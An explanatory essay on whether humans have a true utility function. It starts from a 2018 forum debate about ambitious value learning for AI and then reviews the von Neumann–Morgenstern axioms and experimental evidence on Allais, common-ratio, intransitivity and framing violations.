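# Whether humans have a true utility function, and whether a ranking of action sequences can supply one

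## The dispute and the theory of utility behind it

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. Economists and decision theorists use such functions to describe choice under uncertainty. The best-known argument for this comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function, meaning its average weighted by probability. Real people break these conditions, and many writers conclude that humans have no true utility function. Whether that follows is an old question about rationality. It became a practical one when AI safety researchers began to ask what a machine that served people well would have to maximise.

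### The exchange of 2018

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published *What is ambitious value learning?* as part of *Value Learning*, his sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want. Ambitious value learning is the proposal to learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, and to have an AI system maximise it. A system that imitates people can at best match them, but a more capable system that pursued what they care about could do better for them than they could themselves. Shah told a commenter that the proposal was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. He only wanted to know whether it could define the right behaviour in principle, so he assumed infinite computing power and any data, including records of what a person does in simulated worlds with fake memories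 of her life so far.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about decision theory and ethics, doubted that even this much data would be enough. He argued that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so observing her in many simulated lives seems unable to yield one complete and consistent utility function. Shah partly answered this by proposing to start from the person as she is today, including her memories, and count all of that as part of her. But he conceded that anyone who accepts Dai's point has a really good reason to think the search for the true human utility function is doomed, along with every scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility.

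Dai was less pessimistic. He suggested that an AI could perhaps first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn the full utility function only from lives that go that way. Shah replied that this idea contains a mistake model, an account of which human choices and judgements are errors and which express what the person values. Dai's version allows that people may be wrong in anything they do, but not in what they say about how they want to live. Dai thought he was almost certainly wrong about how he wanted to live, too. He wrote that he wanted to be free from manipulation by an AI only because he did not know how to let one argue with him about his values safely.

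Shah then pointed out that the whole conversation assumed a true utility function exists, and he thought they could do without that assumption. They could replace "true utility function" with "utility function that encodes the optimal actions" for bringing about the best possible universe, and the argument would stay the same. Missing that target need not be a disaster, since the AI might fall only very slightly short of optimal.

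Lukas Gloor, who writes on moral philosophy and AI, answered that the replacement felt just as obscure to him as the original. Shah explained that the rewording was meant to address the claim that humans have no true utility function because our contradictory behaviour violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. He said that one could in theory still rank all action sequences, take the best, and call a function for which it is optimal the one we want. Gloor understood the purpose but still objected that both phrases contain normative words, words about what is better or correct, and that he did not know how one would test whether they apply. Shah agreed that he had been speaking normatively. He held that in principle there is some best way of making the hard judgement calls, and so a best mistake model, though he would not say that it had to be independent of our own judgement.

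### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

The axioms Shah wanted to avoid are conditions on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preference as a comparative attitude. A person weakly prefers A to B if she finds A at least as desirable as B. If she also finds B at least as desirable as A, she is indifferent; otherwise, she strictly prefers A.

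Completeness requires that she can compare any two options. Offered an apple and a pear, she either prefers one or does not mind which she gets. Transitivity requires, for example, that if she likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, then she likes tea at least as much as juice.

For any finite set of options, numbers that reproduce a person's preferences exist if and only if the preferences meet these two conditions, completeness and transitivity. The proof is simple, because one can then rank the options from worst to best, allowing ties, and number them in that order. The result is called an ordinal utility function. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so any other numbers in the same order work equally well.

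That freedom makes ordinal numbers useless for weighing risks, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows. One gamble gives even odds of an option with utility 2 or an option with utility 4, for an average of 3. A second gives even odds of 0 or 5, for an average of 2.5, so it looks worse. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the person's ranking of the four options, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5 and makes that gamble look better.

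Comparing gambles requires cardinal utility, in which the differences between the numbers also have meaning. To get it, von Neumann and Morgenstern extended preferences from outcomes to lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives an example that shows why lotteries are needed. Someone prefers x to y and y to z, and must choose between y for certain and a coin toss between x and z. Her ranking of the three outcomes doesn't determine which she should choose, because it doesn't specify how much better x is than y. The VNM axioms therefore apply completeness and transitivity to lotteries, with certain outcomes as a special case, and add two more conditions.

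Continuity means that if a person likes lottery L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then for some probability p she is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives her L with probability p and N otherwise. Suppose she prefers a concert to a film, and a film to staying at home. She would give up a sure film ticket for a good enough chance of the concert and keep it if the chance were poor, and at some chance in between she would be indifferent.

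Independence requires that a person likes L at least as much as M exactly when she likes a mixture of L and N at least as much as the same mixture of M and N, for any N and any mixture that leaves L and M some chance of coming up. If she prefers pizza to sushi, she prefers a coin toss between pizza and salad to a coin toss between sushi and salad. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate this by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin but not yet shown the result. Her choice matters only if the coin did not land on salad, and in that case she is choosing between pizza and sushi, and she prefers pizza. The reasoning is persuasive, though it assumes that what might have happened on the other side of the coin does not affect how good the pizza is.

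### What the theorem establishes

The theorem runs in both directions. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u such that she weakly prefers L to M exactly when u(L) ≥ u(M), and the utility of each lottery equals the expected utility of its outcomes:

u(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Conversely, if any such function exists, her preferences satisfy all four axioms. A single genuine violation therefore rules out every such function, and the sceptic about human utility functions bases his argument on this.

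Utilities are found by comparing outcomes with gambles. The best outcome is assigned utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. You are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Cardiff then has utility 1, Bangkok 3/4 and Amsterdam 0.

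Independence extends this to every other lottery, because it lets you replace a prize with a gamble that you find equally good. For example, if you replace Bangkok with its equivalent gamble in a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, you get a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam in which Cardiff has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. In the same way, every lottery over the three cities reduces to some chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam as the alternative, and the lottery with the higher chance of Cardiff is better. A 40 per cent chance of Cardiff is therefore slightly better than the coin toss, which is equivalent to a 37.5 per cent chance.

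The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Had you given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, again three quarters of the way up. In general, if u satisfies the expected-utility formula, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The axioms therefore leave the scale and zero point open, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature. The ratio between differences is the same on every scale, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is always three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Because the numbers have no absolute size, they cannot be compared between people. Two travellers can agree on every figure above even if one finds Amsterdam unbearable and Cardiff wonderful, while the other finds both bad and Amsterdam somewhat worse.

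The theorem leaves two things unspecified that affect how widely it applies. The first is what counts as an outcome. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh apply the theorem to entire trajectories, the sequences of states and actions an agent can go through, which the axioms permit. Shah likewise allowed his utility function to depend on the full history of what has happened so far, not just on the final situation.

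Theorists also differ on where the probabilities come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, while many later theorists read them as a person's own degrees of belief. A commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a later forum post about the different claims people make with the term, considered the reliance on objective chances a real weakness, because hardly any choice outside a casino comes with known chances. Another replied that one source of known chances is enough. Suppose you prefer A to B, and are indifferent between a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B, and a bet that pays A if it rains tomorrow and B if it does not. Then you treat rain as 60 per cent likely, and the theorem can be applied using that probability.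 The reply works for a person who can compare the two bets, which is enough for the dispute about humans.

### Three meanings of "has a utility function"

According to the theorem, if a person's preferences obey the axioms, some utility function represents them, though she need not know that function or consult it. How demanding the axioms are depends on what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose, and completeness is satisfied automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers hold that a preference is a judgement which explains the choice, and on that view a person may have no preference in hard cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

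The same words can also express the claim that a mechanism in her brain computes a value for each option and selects the highest. Representation does not imply this. The first of the two commenters on probability pointed out that coherence theorems show at most that an agent must act as if it formed beliefs and then maximised expected value; the agent may have no separate parts that do these jobs. The failure of representation does not rule out such a mechanism either, because a brain could compute one value per option and still, through noise or inattention, make choices that no utility function fits.

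The function may instead be a standard for judging her choices, whether or not she meets it. Another participant in that discussion meant it this way. He granted that humans are poorly modelled as perfect maximisers, but defended utility theory as a theory of what we can coherently value on reflection.

Shah needs a utility function that serves as a standard for what people do, not just a representation of it. He wrote further down the thread that by "true human utility function" he meant "a single function that when perfectly maximized leads to the optimal outcome". Suppose a chess player wants to win but plays badly. A function that represents her moves ranks her blunders highest, so an AI that maximised it would make the same blunders. An AI that maximised a function representing her wish to win would play better than she can. Both functions can be made to fit the record of her games,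 given suitable assumptions about her skill, and preferring the second means deciding that some of her moves were mistakes.

Gloor is also talking about a standard, and he asks what makes one standard the correct one. He does not think the workings of his brain settle this. He wrote that the code that runs him cares, in a sense, about comfort, romance and the esteem of others, but that he identifies with the life goals he holds on reflection. He saw no more reason to count those implicit drives as his values than to count his cognitive biases. Neither his position nor Shah's requires the brain to compute a utility function.

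Dai doubted that a utility function could be learned from what a person does across many possible lives. This would require her behaviour in all those lives to express one set of values, and he expected it to express several. His two-stage proposal discards most of that behaviour and uses only the lives she would have preferred as evidence.

The people Shah was answering begin with the fact that, by the theorem, if someone's preferences over lotteries violate the axioms, no utility function represents those preferences in the expected-utility sense. To conclude that no utility function can serve as the standard for her choices, they need a further premise, such as that the standard must be derived from her actual preferences, including their inconsistencies.

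## Experiments on whether people obey the axioms

An experimenter can show that someone breaks the VNM axioms without measuring her utilities, by finding a few choices that no assignment of utilities could produce together. Most experiments of this kind test independence, using variants of two problems that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

### The Allais choices

The better-known problem consists of two questions. Allais set it in francs, but many later versions use dollars. The first question offers a choice between A and B:

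- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

The second offers a choice between C and D:

- C: an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. A makes them rich for certain, and they do not want to risk that for the chance of more. In the second question they will probably win nothing either way, so they give up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large.

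No utility function allows this. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

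The second and fourth lines contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so saying that a fifth million matters less than the first does not help. Someone can choose A and D without breaking the axioms only if they are exactly indifferent between the options in each pair.

A table of lottery tickets, as in *On rereading Savage* (2021), an article about the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, shows where independence comes in. Imagine a draw from 100 tickets:

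| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

In each question, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you choose. If you cover the column for those tickets, A looks exactly like C, and B like D. Independence requires that your choice not depend on that column, so people who choose A and D violate it.

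Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky brought both of Allais's problems to a wide audience in *Prospect Theory* (1979). In their version of the first problem, participants chose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also chose between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko infer from the published percentages that about 59 per cent of participants took the certain 2,400 in the first choice and the 33 per cent chance of 2,500 in the second.

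The common-ratio effect comes from Allais's other problem. When Kahneman and Tversky offered 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, 80 per cent of participants took the certain sum. When they offered a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000. The second question divides the chances in the first by four. If we set u(0) to 0, preferring the certain sum means u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000), and dividing by four gives 0.25 u(3,000) > 0.2 u(4,000). Anyone who maximises expected utility and takes the certain 3,000 must therefore also take the 25 per cent chance of 3,000.

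*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reports that the raw data from this experiment are lost, so nobody can count the participants who switched. But if the same people answered both questions, at least 45 per cent of them must have switched, because 80 and 65 add up to 45 more than 100.

### How far the effects depend on the questions

Later experimenters varied the prizes, the probabilities and the wording, and got very different results. Blavatskyy and colleagues compiled 81 versions of the Allais problem, with 8,947 pairs of answers. In 38 versions, significantly more people chose A and D than chose B and C. In 27 there was no clear difference, and in 16 more people chose B and C. The common-ratio effect appeared somewhat more consistently. Of 143 versions, with 14,909 pairs of answers, 85 showed the usual effect, 43 showed none and 15 showed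 the opposite.

The usual Allais pattern is more likely when the prizes are huge and imaginary, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. It also depends on how the probabilities are divided. Moving from A to B takes eleven percentage points from the middle prize, and Allais gave ten of them to the top prize and one to the chance of nothing. When experimenters divide the eleven points evenly, choosing B and C tends to become the more common violation.

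Blavatskyy and colleagues call the Allais paradox "a fragile empirical finding", but this fragility is not much support for independence. Choosing B and C contradicts expected utility just as choosing A and D does, because the same derivation works with every inequality reversed. Their review includes four experiments by Baillon and colleagues (2016) with real prizes of up to about $35. In these, between 39 and 56 per cent of participants made the equivalent of choosing B and C, and only 3 to 6 per cent made the equivalent of choosing A and D. About half the participants therefore violated independence, mostly in the opposite direction to the Allais paradox.

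DeKay, Schley and colleagues, in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, ran seven new studies with 2,391 participants and found that the common-ratio effect became weaker but did not go away when people knew that a gamble would run many times. Repetition might help people obey the axioms because good and bad luck would average out, and earlier research had suggested that it makes the effect disappear.

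### Whether noise explains the results

People often answer the same question differently when asked it again. This makes all these results harder to interpret, because random errors can make someone's choices show a common-ratio effect that isn't in their preferences.

Suppose a woman maximises expected utility and prefers the certain 3,000. She therefore also prefers the 25 per cent chance of 3,000. But the difference in expected utility between her options is only a quarter as large in the second question, so she is more likely to pick the wrong one. If she errs 10 per cent of the time in the first question and 40 per cent of the time in the second, she will show the common-ratio effect in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of cases and its opposite in only 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 per cent. An experiment with many such people would show a strong effect, although nobody's preferences violate independence.

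To avoid this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues asked 900 online participants to name the amounts that would make two options equally good (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, 2024). For example, one can ask which prize would make a 90 per cent chance of winning it as good as $27 for certain, and which prize would make a 9 per cent chance of winning it as good as a 10 per cent chance of $27. Someone who maximises expected utility must give the same answer to both questions. If her errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they should roughly cancel out over many answers. The team found no systematic common-ratio preference in these valuations. They also gave the same participants ordinary choices, and showed how noise could produce the common-ratio effect in those choices.

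Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that whether a common-ratio effect is evidence against expected utility depends on the kind of noise. The woman in the example above has one utility function and makes errors in applying it. But a person's utility function could instead fluctuate, so that she always maximises expected utility but does not always use the same function. Every function that favours the certain 3,000 also favours the 25 per cent chance of 3,000. With this kind of noise, people should therefore choose the safer option equally often in both questions, and a common-ratio effect would be evidence against expected utility.

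McGranaghan and colleagues propose a test that works for both kinds of noise. It checks whether the majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one. The majority does so in 41 per cent of the 143 designs and switches the other way in 7 per cent. In their own choice experiments, each switch happens in 10 per cent of cases.

This test treats a group of people as if it were one person, which can mislead. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both questions and one third prefer the riskier. If the people who prefer the safer option answer the second question at random, only a third of the group will choose the safer option there. The majority will have switched, although everyone's preferences obey independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider this possibility but point out that a test which allows for it hardly ever detects violations. They simulated choices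 from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Their own test detected the violation in about 97 per cent of simulations, and the more permissive test in almost none.

Experiments are better when they collect many answers from each person. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices eleven times, and paid them according to one choice picked at random. In the choices designed to test independence, the students gave the same answer all eleven times in only 42 per cent of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once.

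To separate preferences from noise, the researchers also recorded how long each answer took. People tend to decide faster, and make fewer errors, when one option is much better for them than the other. Suppose a student chooses x more often than y, and this remains true when we count only the answers she gave within one second, two seconds, or any other time limit. Then she prefers x under every model that fits her data, within a very broad class, whatever shape the noise takes. The time-limit condition held for almost 90 per cent of the choices, and the researchers drew no conclusion from the rest.

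The common-ratio effect persisted. In one problem, 61 per cent of the students with clear preferences preferred the riskier option when both options were unlikely to pay off, but only 9 per cent did when the safer option was certain, so at least 52 per cent reversed their preference. In the other two common-ratio problems, at least 54 and 37 per cent reversed. The Allais pattern was weaker, with at least 15 and 18 per cent reversing in two problems and no significant effect in the third.

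McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, who had earlier blamed noise, ran the newest large experiment. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026) reports valuations and choices from 2,102 people, using 20 combinations of probabilities. This time the team did find a common-ratio preference, which grew stronger the further the second question scaled down the chances and disappeared when the scaling was mild. The usual Allais pattern appeared with probabilities close to those Allais had used, but with many others, participants clearly tended in the opposite direction.

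On average, the participants also liked a mixture of two options better than either option alone, a pattern that neither expected utility nor the leading alternatives to it predict. For example, the experiment included a certain $27, a 90 per cent chance of $35, and a gamble that pays $27 with probability 90 per cent, $35 with probability 9 per cent and nothing with probability 1 per cent. This last gamble is the same as drawing lots between the other two options, with a nine in ten chance of getting the certain $27, so its expected utility must lie between theirs. Individuals varied widely, and the most common combination of the three tendencies accounted for only 15 per cent of observations. The team estimates that about half the variation in the valuations was noise and the other half reflects differences in preference, so the two sides now disagree less about whether independence fails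 than about where and in which direction.

### Cycles of preference

Transitivity fails if someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that under certain conditions people produce such cycles consistently and predictably. This can happen when they compare gambles one feature at a time. Suppose a man ignores any difference in probability of less than five percentage points. He prefers a 46 per cent chance of £11 to a 50 per cent chance of £10 because the prize is bigger. For the same reason, he prefers a 42 per cent chance of £12 to the 46 per cent chance of £11. But he prefers the 50 per cent chance of £10 to the 42 per cent chance of £12, because the eight-point difference in probability is too large for him to ignore, and this completes the cycle.

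Noise complicates this test as well. Tversky himself wrote that people don't always give the same answer to the same question, so preference should be defined probabilistically. The usual approach says that a person prefers x to y if she chooses x more than half the time, and looks for cycles in these majorities. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that the majorities can form a cycle even if the person never has cyclic preferences. Suppose that, from best to worst, she ranks the options x, y, z on a third of occasions, y, z, x on another third, and z, x, y on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but she chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time.

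A stricter test follows from this. Any transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle. If each of a person's choices follows some transitive ranking, then her probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x add up to at most 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. Regenwetter and colleagues fitted models of this kind to data from earlier experiments, and found that the results of many studies designed to produce cycles were consistent with transitive preferences.

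Passing the test does not prove that a person's preferences are transitive. Someone whose preferences followed a cycle in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest of the time would choose each option in each pair equally often. Her three probabilities would add up to 1.5, so she would pass even though her preferences were never transitive. In a published comment, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) pointed out that the approach also assumes that a person picks at random from her mixture of preferences each time she chooses. That assumption would be false for someone who keeps one ranking for a while and then changes her mind.

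Replications of Tversky's experiment have not settled the matter. Some found the cycle he predicted in very few people. But Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and found that a model of feature-by-feature comparison fits most participants well, and that many of them had cycles in their majority choices, as the model predicts. Regenwetter and colleagues consider such cycles inconclusive.

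The response-time method avoids this dispute because it identifies a person's preference within each pair separately, without assuming that her preferences are transitive. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), a related paper by three of them, applied the method to risky choices and found violations of transitivity that noise cannot explain. Such results show that real cycles exist, but they give only a lower limit on how common the cycles are, because the method can miss genuine preferences.

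### Prices, choices and descriptions

A person can also give contradictory answers to two kinds of question about the same gambles. She might choose a 90 per cent chance of £10 over a 20 per cent chance of £45, but say that the first is worth £8 to her and the second £9. Psychologists and economists call this a preference reversal. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reports that people in experiments quite often choose the gamble to which they give the lower value.

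If all her answers express preferences, those preferences form a cycle. She prefers the first gamble to the second, regards the second as equal to £9, prefers £9 to £8, and regards £8 as equal to the first gamble. The alternative, as Braga notes, is that her preferences depend on how she is asked, so that pricing and choosing bring out different ones. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, found evidence of this when they presented the same gambles in three ways. The most common answers showed the usual common-ratio effect when participants chose between the gambles, but were consistently risk-averse when participants rated how happy each gamble would make them. This is also a reason to be careful with McGranaghan and colleagues' valuations, because if people's prices regularly differ from their choices, a study of prices cannot show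 that the choices are only noise.

The way lotteries are described also affects people's choices. Blavatskyy and colleagues include an experiment by Conlisk (1989), in which 236 people answered the standard Allais questions with large imaginary prizes. About 44 per cent chose A and D, and 7 per cent chose B and C. Another 212 people answered a version with the same prizes and overall probabilities, but in which the lotteries unfolded in stages. Only 11 per cent of them chose A and D, while 17 per cent chose B and C.

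Framing effects like this one are a deeper problem than the Allais choices themselves. The theory defines a lottery only by its outcomes and their probabilities, so two descriptions of the same lottery are the same option and have the same utility. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B under one description and B to A under another. Because her preferences depend on the description, there is no answer to which lottery she prefers, and we need that answer before we can test whether her preferences are transitive or obey independence.

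Some apparent failures of independence may even be framing effects. In *Reconsidering the common ratio effect*, Schmidt and Seidl (2014) break the reasoning behind the common-ratio problem into three assumptions. Suppose you prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The first assumption, compound independence, implies that you also prefer a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 to a 25 per cent chance of playing the 80 per cent gamble. The second, reduction, is that you treat a 25 per cent chance of an 80 per cent chance as a 20 per cent chance. The third, coalescing, is that you merge separate chances of the same result. Here you have a 75 per cent chance of not getting to play and a 5 per cent chance of playing and losing, and you treat these as one 80 per cent chance of winning nothing.

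Someone who satisfies all three assumptions cannot show the common-ratio effect. But only the first assumption concerns preferences between different lotteries. The other two require only that preferences not depend on how a lottery is described. A person could therefore show the effect because she reacts to the description, yet still obey independence whenever the problem is set out in stages.

### Completeness and continuity

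Completeness is hard to test because most experiments on risky choice make participants pick one of two options, which hides any inability to compare them. To detect that inability, an experimenter must offer another response, such as postponing the decision, leaving it to a coin or declining to rank the options. Even then the result is ambiguous, because someone who tosses a coin may be unable to compare the options, may be exactly indifferent between them or may enjoy leaving things to chance.

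People's preference for mixtures is ambiguous in the same way. Choosing a mixture of a certain $27 and a gamble on $35 lets chance decide between them, which could appeal to someone who cannot decide for herself. But McGranaghan and colleagues can explain most of the pattern without assuming any gaps in people's preferences. In their model, people weigh the overall chance of winning something against the value of what they might win. The model assigns a number to every lottery, so it yields a complete ranking, but that ranking violates independence.

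People who change their answer when a choice is repeated may still have a preference. The Zurich students gave mixed answers in most of the choices that tested independence, yet their response times pointed to a clear preference in almost 90 per cent of them. The method cannot establish that the students lacked a preference in the remaining tenth, because it starts from models in which people have underlying preferences, and near-indifference or heavy noise would produce the same data.

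Direct evidence on continuity is even scarcer, partly because no number of refusals can refute the axiom. It requires only that a person be indifferent at some probability, and she might accept a smaller risk than any the experimenter has tested. Someone who refuses to risk her life for £1,000 at odds of one in a million may still accept at one in a billion.

*On rereading Savage* argues indirectly from a related axiom of Savage's called small-event continuity. This axiom requires that if you prefer one option to another, you can divide the possible events so finely that changing what happens in any one of them would not alter your preference. The article presents the Allais choices as a conflict between this axiom and aversion to risk. Someone might value the certainty of A so much that a single losing ticket would spoil it. But one losing ticket in a hundred is a 1 per cent chance of losing,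 and she might not mind one in ten million. The Allais choices are therefore much weaker evidence against continuity than against independence.

### How many people violate the axioms

The proportion of people who violate independence depends heavily on the question. The review by Blavatskyy and colleagues includes experiments by Huck and Müller (2012) with a representative sample of the Dutch population. With imaginary prizes in the millions, 49 per cent of 401 people violated expected utility in one direction or the other. With real prizes of up to about $28, 26 per cent of 524 people did. In a laboratory experiment with students and the same small real prizes, 8 per cent of 74 did. Across all the experiments in the review, the share ranges from 5 to 74 per cent.

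People who answered at random would violate expected utility theory half the time, so a violation rate of 49 per cent does not by itself show that half the population has preferences that conflict with the theory. In most of the experiments, however, the answers were clearly not random.

A low rate of violations can also mislead, because a person whose preferences violate independence will still answer most questions consistently. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated the choices that one version of prospect theory predicts for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 of them (10.5 per cent) produced a common-ratio reversal. In the rest, one option was usually so much better than the other that the violation did not show. Students who choose consistently in one Allais test may therefore still violate independence in another.

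The Zurich experiment gives the firmest estimate, because it accounts for noise person by person. In two of the three common-ratio problems, at least half the students with clear preferences violated independence, and in the other, at least a third did. The students were a small group from one university, so the figure for people in general could be higher or lower. There is good evidence of genuine transitivity violations, but no agreed figure for how many people commit them. The experiments described here do not establish how often people violate completeness or continuity. For about half of the Zurich students, the failures of independence alone rule out a utility function that represents their preferences.

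## Whether the violations are mistakes or show that no utility function is there

The VNM theorem is about preferences, but experiments record choices. Suppose a woman prefers C to D in the second Allais question but chooses D because she has misjudged the odds. Her answers contradict each other, but her preferences may still fit a utility function. A violation therefore counts against an underlying utility function only if the choice was not a mistake.

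The Zurich students' response times indicate that many violations would remain even if people made no random slips, but people also make systematic errors. A shopper who never remembers that one shop adds tax at the till will pick the wrong shop every week without hesitation. Asking her again or timing her won't reveal the mistake. You would have to tell her about the tax and see whether she changes shops.

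### Telling people that they have broken an axiom

Savage himself revised one of his choices. When Allais put his questions to him in Paris in 1952, Savage chose A and D. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he explained that he had then drawn up a table of lottery tickets like the one in the previous section. He looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where his choice made a difference, and on those he preferred the certain prize, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He admitted that preferences are subjective and so cannot be wrong in one sense, but he thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense, and that he had "corrected an error". *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens with this passage.

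Independence did not determine which answer Savage should correct. Switching from A to B would also have removed the contradiction, but it would have left him with a different utility function. He had to decide to trust his feeling about tickets 1 to 11 more than his feeling about the whole lottery. Allais would have decided the other way. Someone who chooses A because it is certain has taken tickets 12 to 100 into account, since they are part of what makes it certain.

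Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried both arguments on other people in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). Participants answered the Allais questions, read an argument against their answers and then had a chance to change them. Few of those who had violated independence changed their answers. The study had only 29 participants and imaginary prizes, but Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 and also found that violations persist after people read Savage's argument, according to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026). This is evidence that the violations are not mistakes, but it is weaker than it looks because people who have not followed the argument will also keep their answers.

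### Letting people choose the axioms first

To avoid lecturing participants, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The participants had not yet seen any of the lotteries, which were represented by coloured circles. Each participant could either let a rule choose for her or choose for herself. If she accepted transitivity, for example, and picked blue over orange and orange over green, the experimenters would choose blue over green for her. Her decision could affect what she earned, so she had a reason not to accept a rule out of politeness.

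The list also contained the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of independence, someone who prefers pizza to sushi must prefer a coin toss between sushi and salad to one between pizza and salad. If people had accepted the opposites as readily as the axioms, their acceptance of the axioms would mean nothing. They accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent. For independence, the figures were 83 and 14 per cent.

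The participants then answered 33 questions about lotteries, most taken from earlier experiments that had found violations. Those who wanted to follow an axiom were as likely to break it as those who didn't want to. Of those who had accepted independence, 75 per cent broke it at least once.

Finally, the experimenters showed each participant the rules she had accepted and broken, next to the choices that broke them. She could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Across all six axioms in the experiment, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. But the average hides large differences between the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck also repeated the experiment online with 500 people,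 using only independence and its opposite for this comparison:

| Rule that participants accepted and broke | Cases | Changed the choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
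| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, participants made changes that fit none of these columns.

People mostly took back their violations of transitivity, but their most common response to violating independence was to do nothing. The online participants changed their choices to fit independence no more often than to fit its absurd opposite. Some people apparently fit their choices to whatever rule they have ticked, so a changed answer is poor evidence that someone accepts the axiom.

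The online participants also answered ten puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, a common test of whether someone stops to think. Among those who scored below average, 36 per cent changed their choices to fit independence and 17 per cent gave it up. Among those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that such correlations are hard to interpret. Still, if clear thinking led people to independence, one would expect the better scorers to side with it more often.

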